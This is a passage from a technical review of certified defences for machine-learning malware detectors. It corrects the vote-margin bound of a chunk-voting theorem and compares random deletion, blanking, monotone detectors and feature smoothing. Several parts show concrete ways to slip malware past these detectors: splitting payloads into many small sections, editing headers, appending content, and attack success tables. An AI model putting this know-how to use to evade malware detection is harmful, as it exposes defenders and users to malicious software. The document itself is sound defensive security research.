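This is correct, but it does not lead to the theorem. If the malicious count could fall by Δ while the benign count rose by Δ, the margin would fall by 2Δ, so the inequality alone supports only the patch condition. Getting below 2Δ depends on the fact that new chunks add votes without removing any. The paper makes this point when discussing append attacks and adds that one existing chunk may be affected. The formula allows one vote for that chunk, although a chunk that switches sides changes the margin by two.

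The correct count takes only a few lines. It is a new derivation, not a published result. Suppose that an insertion changes a existing chunks and creates k new ones. In the worst case, all the changed chunks go from malicious to benign, so n_m falls by a and n_b rises by a. The new chunks all vote benign, so n_b rises by a further k. Therefore

M(x′) ≥ M(x) − (2a + k).

A malicious verdict is safe if its margin M(x) is at least 2a + k, and a benign verdict is safe if its margin is at least 2a + k + 1. A patch is the special case k = 0. One changed chunk and ⌈p/z⌉ new ones can reduce the margin by up to ⌈p/z⌉ + 2, which equals Δ + 1.

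Whether an insertion reaches this worst case depends on the free space in the last chunk of the part that the attacker extends. Let s be the number of padding zeros in that chunk. If s = 0, the payload starts on a chunk boundary, so a = 0 and k = ⌈p/z⌉. Otherwise, the payload first replaces padding zeros, so a = 1 and k = ⌈(p − s)/z⌉, or k = 0 if the whole payload fits in the free space.

A small example refutes the theorem as published. Let z = 2,048 and take a malicious file with ten chunks, the last holding 1,536 bytes of content and 512 zeros. Six chunks, including the last, vote malicious and four vote benign. An attacker adds 1,024 bytes to the end of the last section. The theorem gives Δ = ⌈1,024/2,048⌉ + 1 = 2, and the margin is 2, so it certifies the file. But the first 512 new bytes go into the tenth chunk and can change its vote to benign, which ties the vote at 5 to 5. The other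 512 bytes form an eleventh chunk. If that chunk also votes benign, the detector classifies the file as benign by 6 votes to 5.

The theorem is stated for every base classifier, so one classifier that behaves this way is enough for a counterexample. One such classifier is a network that labels a chunk benign whenever it contains a certain rare byte sequence, since the attacker can write that sequence into both chunks. The counterexample also doesn't depend on padding or on any change to the section table. If the last 1,536 bytes belong to an overlay, the attacker can append the payload to the end of the file.

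The table below shows the most the margin can fall at z = 2,048 for sections whose sizes are multiples of 512 bytes. It leaves out edits to the headers. The theorem requires a margin of 2 in every case.

| Free space in the last chunk | 512 new bytes | 1,024 new bytes | 1,536 new bytes | 2,048 new bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 bytes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,024 bytes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
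| 1,536 bytes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first row shows the opposite error, where the theorem requires one vote too many because a payload that starts on a chunk boundary changes no existing votes. With 512-byte chunks, sections usually start on a boundary. An overlay can have any length, so appending to an existing overlay can still change one more vote than the theorem allows for.

When the theorem requires a margin one vote too small, the error matters only for files whose margin is exactly Δ. If the ten-chunk file had eleven chunks, its margin would be odd. The smallest odd margin that passes the theorem's test is 3, which is enough.

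The paper does not appear to have been corrected. A September 2025 copy of the first author's web page still lists it as a 2024 preprint, with no journal version, erratum or link to code. *EXE-Bench*, which Gibert and Demetrio co-wrote in 2026, describes the paper's condition only as a large enough majority. Replacing Δ with Δ + 1 would fix the bound for a single payload that requires no other change to the file.

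### The headers change too

Many insertions require changes to the headers. For example, a new section adds an entry to the section table and raises the recorded number of sections. The theorem covers altered files that differ from the original "only in an adversarial payload of size p". Read literally, this excludes any file whose headers have changed. But the proof includes newly created sections among the places the attacker may insert the payload.

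Let h be the number of existing header chunks that contain an edited byte. Each can switch its vote, so a new section can lower the margin by

2h + ⌈p/z⌉.

Padding starts the new section on its own chunk boundary, so no other existing chunk changes. Even with h = 1, the total is Δ + 1, again one vote over the theorem's limit. With h = 2, it is Δ + 3.

An entry in the section table takes up 40 bytes. With 512-byte chunks, the number of sections is often in the first chunk of the headers and the new entry in the second, so h = 2 is realistic. With 2,048-byte chunks, headers of 1,024 bytes fit into one chunk and h = 1. A defender can avoid tracking individual fields by assuming that every header chunk changes. For the 20-chunk file with a margin of 8, the exact rule gives these limits:

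| Insertion | Header chunks that change | Largest safe payload |
|---|---|---|
| Appended after the last section | 0 | 4,096 bytes |
| New section | 1 | 3,072 bytes |
| New section | 2 | 2,048 bytes |

The theorem gives 3,584 bytes for all three, which is too cautious for the first and too generous for the others.

An empty section shows the omission most clearly. In *EXE-Bench*, the attack sometimes injected empty sections, each with a complete entry in the section table, because some donor programs lacked the type of section it copies. The payload size is then zero and Δ is 1. A file with six malicious votes and five benign passes the theorem's test, but if the new entry changes the header's vote to benign, the file has five malicious votes and six benign.

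For several new sections, the published rule has votes to spare. If an attacker adds K sections of sizes p_1 to p_K, the sum of the separate values of Δ is

⌈p_1/z⌉ + … + ⌈p_K/z⌉ + K.

The K extra votes account for existing chunks next to each payload, but a new section touches none of these. The actual fall is the same sum with 2h in place of K, so the published rule is sufficient if 2h ≤ K. If two header chunks change, the fall can exceed the bound by three votes with one new section and by two votes with two, but it stays within the bound with four or more. For Gibert and colleagues' experiment with ten new sections, the bound holds for up to five changed header chunks, assuming that they summed Δ over the sections as their theorem requires.

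Very many sections can also force the headers to grow. Fifty entries take up 2,000 bytes, too many for 1,024-byte headers. At z = 512, the enlarged headers would need at least three more chunks, each adding a vote. The 50 spare votes in the published sum easily cover these.

Extending existing sections has the opposite effect, because the votes missing from the published sum accumulate. Suppose three sections each end with a chunk holding 1,536 bytes at z = 2,048, and the attacker adds 1,024 bytes to each section. Each extension can account for three votes and the edited header for two, for a total of 11, while the published sum is 6. With 512-byte chunks and sections that fill their last chunks, the same extensions add six new chunks, with one vote each. The header adds two votes per changed chunk, so the total is 8 if one header chunk changes and 10 if two do. The published sum is 9.

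The attacker may also overwrite existing slack space at the end of a section before adding new bytes. The detector treats slack space as ordinary content, so overwriting it counts as a patch. Each chunk the patch touches can reduce the margin by two votes, even if the section ends exactly on a chunk boundary.

Counting two votes for every edited header chunk may seem too strict, since the attacker can't freely choose most of these edits. If an attacker inserts up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section, and the file alignment is 512, the sections can move by only eight different distances. For each distance, the new offsets follow from the old ones. A detector could generate the resulting versions of the headers, classify them, and set h to zero if none changes a vote. The certificate would then have to be limited to this kind of insertion, with no other edits to the headers.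 This method would be harder to apply when the attacker adds a new section, because the section's entry includes an eight-byte name that the attacker can choose.

### Many small sections

Padding gives every part of a file at least one whole chunk. At z = 2,048, a new section of 512 bytes is padded with 1,536 zeros and gets a full vote. An attacker who splits 2,048 bytes into four such sections therefore gains four votes instead of one. At z = 4,096, splitting a payload into 512-byte sections can multiply its votes by eight. *EXE-Bench* gives 32,768 bytes as an example of a fixed chunk size. If a detector padded every section to that length, a 512-byte section would get one vote, the same as a section 64 times as large.

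Suppose a malicious file gives 40 chunks of 2,048 bytes after padding, with 30 malicious votes and 10 benign. Adding one section of 9,728 bytes, about 12% of the padded file's size, creates five new chunks. Together with a changed header, these can reduce the margin from 20 to 13. Dividing the same 9,728 bytes into 19 sections of 512 bytes creates 19 new chunks. If the header's vote switches and all the new chunks vote benign, the count is 29 malicious to 30 benign, and the malware passes as benign.

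A certificate that limits the total payload to 9,728 bytes but not the number of sections would therefore be false for this file. Applying the published rule to each section separately avoids this error. The rule then requires a margin of 38, nearly twice the 21 that the exact rule requires, so the certificate is not issued. The false certificate comes from applying the single-payload formula to the total, which gives Δ = 6.

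A defender who wants to cover every way of dividing the payload can use the worst case over all section sizes. Suppose that an attacker adds K non-empty sections with a total of P bytes, and that each size is a multiple of the file alignment F. If F and z are powers of two and F is no larger than z, the sections create at most

K + ⌊(P − K × F)/z⌋

new chunks. The first F bytes of each section are enough to create a chunk, and the bytes left over can create another only when they fill the space that remains. A malicious verdict is safe against these insertions if its margin is at least this number plus 2h, plus one vote for each chunk that the section table adds to the headers. The attacker writes the headers, so it is sensible to set F to 512 even if the original file uses a larger alignment.

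At z = 512 the formula reduces to P/512 for any number of sections, so the attacker gains nothing by splitting the payload, apart from any growth in the headers. Accuracy on unaltered files doesn't measure this advantage of 512-byte chunks. The advantage disappears for programs with a file alignment below 512 bytes.

Another possible repair is to weight each vote by the share of the chunk that holds real content. A 512-byte section would then have a quarter of a vote at z = 2,048. If an insertion of P bytes changes existing chunks that hold c bytes between them, the weighted margin falls by at most

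(P + 2c)/z.

With these weights, the number of new sections matters only through their effect on the headers. In the 40-chunk example, the 19 sections would gain 4.75 votes in total. Headers of 1,024 bytes would have half a vote, so flipping that vote would reduce the margin by one vote instead of two. This suggestion is untested, and the weights would change verdicts on unaltered files, especially short ones. In a program with one informative header and several large data sections, the header would have even less influence than before.

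### Certified accuracy against inserted content

Gibert and colleagues report certified accuracy for payloads of 1% to 100% of each file's length. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, they certify 95.83% of test files against a payload of 1%, compared with the detector's 96.06% accuracy on unaltered files. The middle column of the table below gives more of their results, and the last column gives those for a patch half the payload's size.

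| Payload, share of file | Certified against insertion | Certified against a patch of half that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.47% | 95.36% |
| 10% | 94.94% | 94.77% |
| 20% | 93.68% | 93.49% |
| 40% | 88.49% | 88.21% |
| 50% | 85.57% | 85.15% |
| 60% | 81.78% | 80.46% |
| 80% | 65.08% | 62.49% |
| 90% | 43.06% | 40.26% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two columns are close because overwriting a chunk can reduce the correct label's lead by two votes, while adding a chunk can reduce it by only one. In a long file, about 75% of the original chunks must vote correctly to withstand either a payload half the file's length or a patch a quarter of its length. For a payload 90% of the file's length, about 95% must vote correctly.

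Certified accuracy reaches zero at 100% because Δ is then N + 1, and no file can have a margin larger than N. That requirement is slightly too strict. If all 20 chunks of the 10,240-byte file vote malicious and an attacker appends another 10,240 bytes, the worst outcome is a 20 to 20 tie, which still counts as malicious, although a payload one chunk larger could reverse the vote.

To recompute these figures exactly, one would need each file's vote margin, the lengths of its parts and the number of header chunks that an insertion changes. The published tables contain only totals. They do, however, limit how much the missing vote can matter. A file certified against a patch of half the payload's size has a margin of at least

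2⌈p/(2z)⌉ + 2,

which is never less than ⌈p/z⌉ + 2, the corrected requirement for a single insertion without header edits. Every such file therefore keeps its certificate under the corrected rule, provided that both tables use the same chunks and votes and apply the tie rule correctly. The first assumption is reasonable at z = 512, where padding adds little or nothing to most files. On these assumptions, the correction costs at most 0.2 percentage points for payloads of up to 20%, 0.4 points at 50%, and 2.8 points at 90%.

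The same limit applies to a new section that changes one header chunk, because it also reduces the vote margin by at most ⌈p/z⌉ + 2 when sections start on chunk boundaries. If two header chunks change, the required margin rises by another two votes and the patch results no longer cover this case. The theorem then falls three votes short, which corresponds to half a percent of the length of a 300 KB file with about 600 chunks. Certified accuracy falls by about 2.2 points for each additional percent between 80% and 90%, so the loss there would be around one point if most test files were this size. The loss would be larger if many files were much shorter, since three votes are a large part of the margin in a file with 20 chunks.

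The results for fixed payload sizes allow a firmer estimate for malware. Gibert and colleagues certified 96.8% of their 500 malicious files against 1,024 bytes inserted after the headers, and 96.6% against both 2,048 and 4,096 bytes. At z = 512 the theorem requires margins of 3, 5 and 9 for these sizes. If the headers end on a chunk boundary and two of their chunks change, the correct requirements are 6, 8 and 12. Every file certified against 4,096 bytes has a margin of at least 9, so at least 96.6% of the files would remain certified against 1,024 and 2,048 bytes, a loss of at most one file. These results don't show how many would remain certified against 4,096 bytes, but raising the required margin from 3 to 9 excluded only one file, so raising it to 12 would probably exclude few more.

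The error can be greater with larger chunks. With MalConv at z = 4,096, certified accuracy is 94.27% for a 2% payload and 91.96% for a 1% patch, a gap of 2.3 points compared with 0.1 at z = 512. For an 80% payload and a 40% patch, the gap is nine points. Padding changes the chunks of many files at this size, so these gaps show only roughly how much the correction lowers certified accuracy. But changing very few votes can flip the majority in a file with five chunks, and at z = 4,096 any program of 16 to 20 KB has about that many.

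## Other guarantees for malware detectors and what they cover

Chunk voting can certify a file against a long contiguous patch but not against a few scattered bytes. Some other defences certify against a limited number of edited bytes anywhere in the file, some against any amount of added content, and one against limited changes to a list of features rather than to the file itself.

### Random deletion and edit distance

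*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) protects MalConv by deleting most of the file at random. The detector makes many copies of the file, deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability p_del, and joins the remaining bytes. MalConv then labels the shortened copies. The file counts as malicious if μ, the probability that a random copy is labeled malicious, is above one half. At p_del = 99.5%, a copy of a 1 MB file keeps about 5,200 bytes, and one of a 10,240-byte file keeps about 51.

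The certificate covers all files within a given edit distance of the input file. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into another. Inserting one byte at the front of a program moves everything after it, but the edit distance between the old and new files is only one.

The proof is simplest for substitutions. Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes, and the detector applies the same random deletion to the original and the altered file. With probability p_del^r, the deletion removes all r overwritten bytes, which leaves two identical copies. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, so

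μ(x′) ≥ μ(x) − (1 − p_del^r).

A malicious verdict is safe if the right-hand side is at least one half. The largest edit distance the certificate covers is therefore

r_max = ⌊log(3/2 − μ) / log p_del⌋.

For insertions and deletions, the proof compares the bytes that the original and edited files contain in the same order. Huang and colleagues show that the same formula covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The formula doesn't depend on where the edits are, so the certificate also covers small insertions in the middle of a section, which chunk voting with padding doesn't cover. At p_del = 99.5%, p_del^100 is about 0.606, so a file is safe from any 100 edits if at least 89.4% of its copies would be labelled malicious.

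This guarantee is statistical because a file of L bytes has 2^L possible deletion patterns, too many to check. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate a lower bound on μ with 95% confidence. If all 4,000 get the same label, the bound is about 99.93% and the certified distance is 137 bytes, one less than if μ were known to be exactly 1. The distance would still be 137 bytes at 99.9% confidence.

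### The 91% result at 128 bytes

The abstract of *RS-Del* reports 91% certified accuracy at an edit distance of 128 bytes. The detailed results support this figure for only one of the two datasets:

| Dataset | Deletion probability | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
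| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The 91% comes from Sleipnir2 at a deletion probability of 99.5%. On VTFeed, the highest probability tested was 99%, at which even a unanimous vote certifies only 68 bytes. Certified accuracy at 128 bytes was therefore zero in every VTFeed setting. The text also gives the loss of ordinary accuracy on VTFeed as no more than 7%, but this is true only at 97% deletion, and the loss at 99% is 12 points.

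VTFeed consists entirely of files submitted to VirusTotal, whereas Sleipnir2 combines malware from VirusShare with benign files from a Windows 7 machine on which the group had installed over 300 software packages. Huang and colleagues suggest that detection may be easy on these datasets because signals such as file size and byte frequencies remain after heavy deletion. These signals could be more informative in Sleipnir2 because its malware and benign files come from separate sources, so the 91% may not hold for other collections.

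The loss of accuracy on Sleipnir2 is small overall but larger on malware. With false alarms held at 0.5%, undefended MalConv misses 1.8% of malicious files and the version with 99.5% deletion misses 6.8%.

Huang and colleagues' method can strengthen the guarantee for malicious verdicts by weakening it for benign ones, which is a good tradeoff for a malware detector. In one setting, the detector flags a file if more than 5% of its copies are labelled malicious, and the base network's threshold is adjusted to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median certified distance rises from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and falls from 137 to 10 bytes for benign ones.

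### The limits of counting bytes

A few hundred bytes is enough to matter for some detectors. When Huang and colleagues ran yara rules on a sample of VTFeed, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. Two published attacks on PE headers typically change 17 and 58 bytes. But the other attacks in the same study change between 17 KB and 2 MB, and even one new 512-byte section is too large for the balanced detector.

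The deletion guarantee is also no stronger for a contiguous patch than for the same number of scattered bytes. To certify a 4,000-byte patch with the balanced threshold, p_del would have to be at least 99.983%. On average, a copy of a 1 MB file would then keep about 180 bytes, and a copy of a 10,240-byte file fewer than two, which is too little for any classifier to do much with.

Huang and colleagues criticize Saha and colleagues' patch model because attack research does not widely assume it and many published attacks violate it. This is a fair objection to a certificate for a single patch, but their own certificate also excludes most of those attacks because the attacks change too many bytes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that certifying against changes of thousands or millions of bytes remains an open problem.

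Certification is slow. Certifying Sleipnir2's 13,904 test files at 95% deletion took 65 hours, about 17 seconds per file, while undefended MalConv classified them all in five minutes. Making the copies takes most of this time. For a 1 MB file at 99% deletion, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds and classifying them took 0.04 seconds. The group had not optimized the program, so a faster version should be possible.

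Another version of the detector deletes whole machine instructions, using a disassembler to find where each begins and ends. The median certificate at 99.5% then covers 137 instructions or other units, which can amount to more bytes. But instructions on ordinary PC processors vary in length, so changing one byte can make a disassembler divide the following code differently, and an attacker's single edit might then count as many. The byte-level certificate avoids this problem because it needs no disassembler.

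### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate leaves long files with far more bytes than short ones. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, vary the rate with the input's length L. In their experiments it is

p_del(L) = max(p_min, 1 − k/L),

so that every sufficiently long input keeps about k elements on average. An attacker who inserts content now also changes the deletion rate, so the old proof no longer works. The new one bounds the combined effect, and the certification program checks every possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at each distance.

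On four text-classification tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the method raised the mean certified distance by more than 50% on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two points. The paper also reports improvements of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts a certificate covers, but that number grows exponentially with distance.

The experiments do not include malware, so the figures here are rough estimates. If copies keep 500 bytes on average, the length of one MalConv window, the largest certified distance for a program of L bytes is about 0.69 × L/500, ignoring the small change in rate that the edits cause. That is about 1,450 bytes for a 1 MB program but only 13 for a 10,240-byte one. It is unknown whether 500 scattered bytes are enough to recognise malware in a large program.

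An edit-distance certificate by Rocamora and colleagues needs no random copies, because it limits how much each edit can change a convolutional network's output. Huang and colleagues report that its accuracy is significantly lower and its guarantees are significantly smaller.

### Blanking out random bytes

In 2023, Gibert and colleagues proposed blanking out random bytes of a program and taking a majority vote over many copies altered this way. Blanking hides as much of the file as deletion does but leaves the visible bytes in place. Gibert and colleagues describe the voting procedure but give no certified attack size for this detector.

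A certificate does exist for this kind of detector if the attacker only overwrites bytes. Huang and colleagues adapted it from Levine and Feizi's earlier work on scattered pixels. Suppose each copy of an L-byte file shows k randomly chosen bytes. A malicious verdict is safe from r overwritten bytes if

μ − 1 + C(L − r, k)/C(L, k) ≥ 1/2,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a copy shows none of the overwritten bytes. If the detector instead blanks out each byte independently with probability p, the fraction becomes p^r, as for deletion. The certificate is again statistical.

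Blanking's guarantee does not cover insertions, because they move the later bytes to new positions and so change the visible bytes in nearly every copy. Blanking is also slower to train than deletion, since the copies keep their full length. With 90% of the bytes hidden, one pass through the Sleipnir2 training set took 1,692 seconds with blanking and 354 with deletion. Huang and colleagues prove that their bound for overwritten bytes is at least as strong as the one for blanking if both detectors hide the same share of bytes and have the same μ. Deletion also had higher certified accuracy in their tests, so there is little reason to prefer blanking for certification.

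### Voting over sampled blocks

Gibert and colleagues' 2024 defence in *IEEE Access* votes over contiguous blocks, each a set percentage of the file's length, rather than cutting the file on a fixed grid. One version picks the blocks' starting positions at random, and the other takes the blocks in order from the start of the file to the end. Blocks may overlap, so one byte can affect several votes, and the random version can miss parts of the file.

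Gibert and colleagues state no certificate for either version, although patches could have one. Suppose the detector draws random blocks of c bytes from a file of L bytes. A patch of p bytes can touch a block from at most p + c − 1 of the L − c + 1 possible starting positions. A malicious verdict is therefore safe if

μ − (p + c − 1)/(L − c + 1) ≥ 1/2.

For a 1 MB file with blocks of 5%, a 4,000-byte patch overlaps at most 5.7% of the blocks, so a malicious verdict would survive the patch if 55.7% of all blocks were labelled malicious. This new calculation would give a statistical certificate if the detector estimated μ from a sample, or an exact one if it classified every block. Ten well-spaced single-byte edits can reach more than half of the blocks, because each byte lies in about 5% of them. Appending content changes the block size, so the argument fails for every block.

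The version with ordered blocks could use an exact count, but only with the correct block positions, and the printed procedure seems to get these wrong. For 100 blocks, each covering 5% of a 10,000-byte file, it starts the blocks 384 bytes apart, so 74 of them would begin beyond the end of the file. The program used in the experiments presumably places them differently.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

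Monotone detectors offer a guarantee that has no limit on the size of a change. In the simplest case, every feature is a count that additions can only raise, and a higher count never lowers the malware score. A file classified as malicious therefore keeps that classification however much an attacker adds. The guarantee is exact and needs only one run of the detector.

A version of MalConv has this property for appended bytes if all the weights in its final layer are non-negative. A new window can then raise some of the filters' highest values but can't lower the total. This blocks the attack in the earlier made-up calculation, which relied on a benign-looking pattern with a weight of −2.

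The guarantee is exact only if the existing content ends on a window boundary. Otherwise, the first appended bytes replace padding in the last 500-byte window and may lower its filter values. An insertion can also move later bytes into different windows. No guarantee covers overwriting, because it can destroy the pattern that produced a high score.

The drawback is that no pattern can count as evidence that a program is benign. In Saha and colleagues' test, a MalConv network with non-negative weights reached 88.36% accuracy, about ten percentage points below the ordinary network and two below DRSM-24. Attacks that repeatedly query the detector still evaded it.

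Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the general condition. Write P ≤ P′ if the attacker's permitted transformations can turn program P into P′. If φ(P) is the list of features and f the score, the two requirements are

P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and
φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) implies f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

The first condition, that adding bytes to a file never lowers a feature's value, is hard to satisfy. If a 1,000-byte file contains 300 copies of one byte value, adding 1,000 other bytes leaves the count at 300 but lowers the proportion from 30% to 15%. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, contains many such proportions, so a monotone classifier that uses them has no guarantee.

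Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features by hand, including the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs that someone has altered the MS-DOS part or removed a digital signature. They argue that an attacker without the malware's source code cannot easily lower the values of these features, and the certificate depends on this argument. But packing tools, which compress a program and restore it when it runs, usually leave few imported functions visible and don't need the source code, so the certificate holds only if the permitted transformations exclude them.

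Gimenez and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. On the 40 features, ordinary boosted decision trees reach 92.3%, monotone ones 76.2%, and a monotone neural network 69.0%. Chance would give 50%, so the certified monotone detectors are rather weak.

### ERDALT and its learned features

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one with suitable features. This is less useful than it sounds, because a robust detector's own verdict can serve as the feature. The published proof also assumes that a permitted change never lowers a robust detector's score, although the paper's definition only requires the score to stay above the threshold. Using the verdict instead of the score fixes the proof but does not help anyone find good features.

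Their system ERDALT tries to learn such features from examples. Suppose an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer, a linear function W, can learn sums like this. Training penalizes W if it turns an observed change in the features, δ, into a negative output. The later layers are monotone. If W(δ) ≥ 0 for every change δ that a single transformation can cause, then after n transformations

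W(φ(P′)) − W(φ(P)) = W(δ₁) + … + W(δₙ) ≥ 0,

and the score cannot have fallen.

The proof requires a finite list of possible changes, all known during training. In the experiments, ERDALT learned from 1,033 altered programs, which cannot cover every transformation an attacker might use. Features such as proportions also change by different amounts in different files. And a penalty only discourages negative outputs, so someone would still have to check that none remain. Gimenez and colleagues state that the learned version is not certified.

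ERDALT's AUC on EMBER features is 93.0%, slightly above the 91.6% of an ordinary neural network and far above the AUCs of the certified detectors. It withstood the group's attacks on 96% of the malware tested, but has no guarantee against other attacks.

### A certificate for features, not files

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* also uses EMBER features, 2,381 of them, but adds randomness. The detector divides them into groups of about 50. For each of 50 copies of the feature list, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds random noise to 10% of the features in the others. A classifier made of decision trees labels each copy, and the majority decides. From the share of majority votes, the detector calculates a lower bound q on the probability of that label and reports a certified radius of

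R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The claim is that no change in the features of length less than R can alter the verdict, where length means the square root of the sum of squared changes.

The formula comes from a theorem by Cohen and colleagues, which requires normally distributed noise on every feature. Here, about 72% of copies keep the exact value of any given feature. Suppose the classifier labels a copy malicious when one feature is at most 5, and the file's value is exactly 5. Then 96% of copies are labelled malicious: those that keep the exact value, those where the feature is zero, and half of those with noise. At σ = 0.3, 48 malicious votes out of 50 give a radius of more than 0.2. But raising the feature to 5.001 switches the label of every copy that keeps the exact value, leaving only 24% malicious. Decision trees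 make such sharp cuts, so the reported radius is not a valid certificate even for changes to the features.

Even a valid radius would guarantee nothing about programs without a proof of how far a permitted change to the file can move its features. The paper gives no such proof. It reports that most automatically rewritten programs have features with a cosine similarity above 99% to the originals, but cosine similarity measures the angle between two feature vectors, not the distance. Two vectors of Euclidean length 1,000 with a similarity of 99% are about 141 apart. EMBER's features also include the file's size in bytes, and the preparation the paper describes does not rescale this feature. Unless the detector rescales it, adding one byte changes it by 1, which exceeds a radius of 0.2.

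For some features, it would be easy to prove a bound on how much editing a file can change them. Appending p bytes to a file of L bytes changes its list of byte proportions by at most 1.42 × p/(L + p), which is less than 0.002 for 1,000 bytes appended to a 1 MB file. Imported functions, header fields and text strings would each need their own bounds. Without these bounds, the method makes votes more stable under random noise but guarantees nothing about altered executables.

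### Three changes to a 1 MB program

The table compares the methods on a malicious 1 MB program. The scattered edit overwrites 100 separate bytes, and the append adds 10 MB after the end. Chunk voting uses 512-byte chunks and the exact count of affected chunks. Deletion and blanking hide 99.5% of the bytes and use a balanced threshold. Percentages refer to the lower bound on the share of malicious labels.

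| Method | Type of guarantee | 100 scattered bytes | One 4,000-byte patch | 10 MB append |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk voting | Exact | Yes, with a margin of 200 votes | Yes, with a margin of 18 votes | No |
| Random deletion | Statistical | Yes, from about 89.4% | No | No |
| Random blanking, with the adapted certificate | Statistical | Yes, from about 89.4% | No | No |
| Random 5% blocks | None published | No | Possible from 55.7% | No |
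| MalConv with non-negative final weights | Exact | No | No | Yes, if the content ends on a window boundary |
| Monotone detector with 40 features | Exact, if the attacker cannot lower a feature | Only if no feature falls | Only if no feature falls | Yes, if no feature falls |
| ERDALT, learned version | None | No | No | No |
| Feature-space smoothing | None for files | No | No | No |

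## What attacks achieved against chunk-voting detectors

The certified accuracies reported so far come from counting votes, but both groups behind chunk voting also attacked their own detectors. Some of their attacks make changes that no certificate covers, such as rewriting instructions throughout the code. The groups also compared voting with detectors that have no certificate.

### Nine attacks on DRSM

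Saha and colleagues tested attacks on 200 malicious test files that the target detector already recognised. An attack succeeded if it produced a working program that the detector labelled benign. In eight of the nine attacks, the attacker could use the network's internal weights. The ninth, GAMMA, copies sections from benign programs into the malware and uses only the detector's verdicts.

Several of the attacks use gradients, which measure how the score would change with each input value. A majority vote gives no useful gradient, because it changes only when a chunk's classification changes. The group therefore calculated gradients through the base classifiers. The table gives the share of files on which each attack succeeded.

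| Where the attack changes the file | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-12 | DRSM-16 | DRSM-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the file, 10 KB | 82.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Slack space, 10 KB | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Header fields | 26.5% | 10% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Some of the MS-DOS bytes | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All editable MS-DOS bytes | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
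| Code, by moving instructions elsewhere | 89.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Code, by replacing instructions in place | 18% | 9.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 1% |
| New sections with benign content (GAMMA) | 24% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The table leaves out the extension of the MS-DOS part, which moves existing bytes. DRSM-20 has the same results as DRSM-24 in every row.

Voting clearly made these attacks less successful, especially with 12 or more chunks. But Saha and colleagues overstate the smallest gain. They write that even their least robust version improves on MalConv by 26.5% to 87.9%, depending on the attack. For the attack on all editable MS-DOS bytes, the success rate falls only from 49.5% to 41.5%, a 16% improvement.

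Of the 32 results for DRSM-12 to DRSM-24 in these eight rows, 28 are exactly 1%, which means that the attack succeeded on two of the 200 files. Such different attacks are unlikely to all succeed on exactly two files by coincidence. Perhaps the attack software handles two of the files badly. Query-only versions of the three header attacks succeeded on none of the 200 files against these detectors.

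The two attacks on code fall outside DRSM's certificate because they change bytes in many places. Saha and colleagues suggest that voting still helps because it divides the altered bytes among several chunks, leaving too few in each to change its label. This is plausible for the attack that moves instructions, since its budget was only 1% of the file's size. But explaining why these edits failed doesn't guarantee that other scattered edits would fail, because spreading edits out helps the attacker in the worst case that the certificate assumes.

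Two of the header attacks succeeded more often against DRSM-8 than against DRSM-4. The group suggests that the altered bytes happen to cover more chunks in DRSM-8, but this explanation is less convincing because a DRSM-8 chunk is 256 KB long, so the headers of nearly any program fit into the first one. The difference may come from the networks themselves, or partly from chance, since each rate is based on only 200 files.

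Voting may also not explain the whole drop for appended bytes. Overwriting the MS-DOS part changes only the first chunk, yet it evaded DRSM-4 on 41.5% of the files, so the first chunk's vote must have decided the verdict in those files. Appending succeeded on only 10% of files, despite its much larger payload. Voting could explain this if most of the files that overwriting got past the detector have two chunks with split votes, because changing the second chunk then achieves nothing. But if most are short enough to have a single voting chunk, appended bytes land in that chunk and voting gives no protection. In that case, either the network for the first chunk depends mostly on the headers, or the search for good bytes to append was too weak.

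Some evidence suggests that the attack's search was weak. Saha and colleagues ran the append attack for only ten iterations, and it failed on files with a score of exactly 1.0. At that score the gradient can round to zero, which leaves the search without a direction. Such a failure is little evidence that no evading version of the file exists.

### A genetic search against smaller chunks

Gibert and colleagues wanted to attack randomized detectors as well, so they replaced gradients with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of ten altered versions of a file, randomly changes some of them, and uses the detector's scores to select the versions for the next round, for up to 50 rounds. They ran it on 500 malicious files, including the few that a detector had missed before the attack, so the figures below are shares of all 500, unlike DRSM's success rates.

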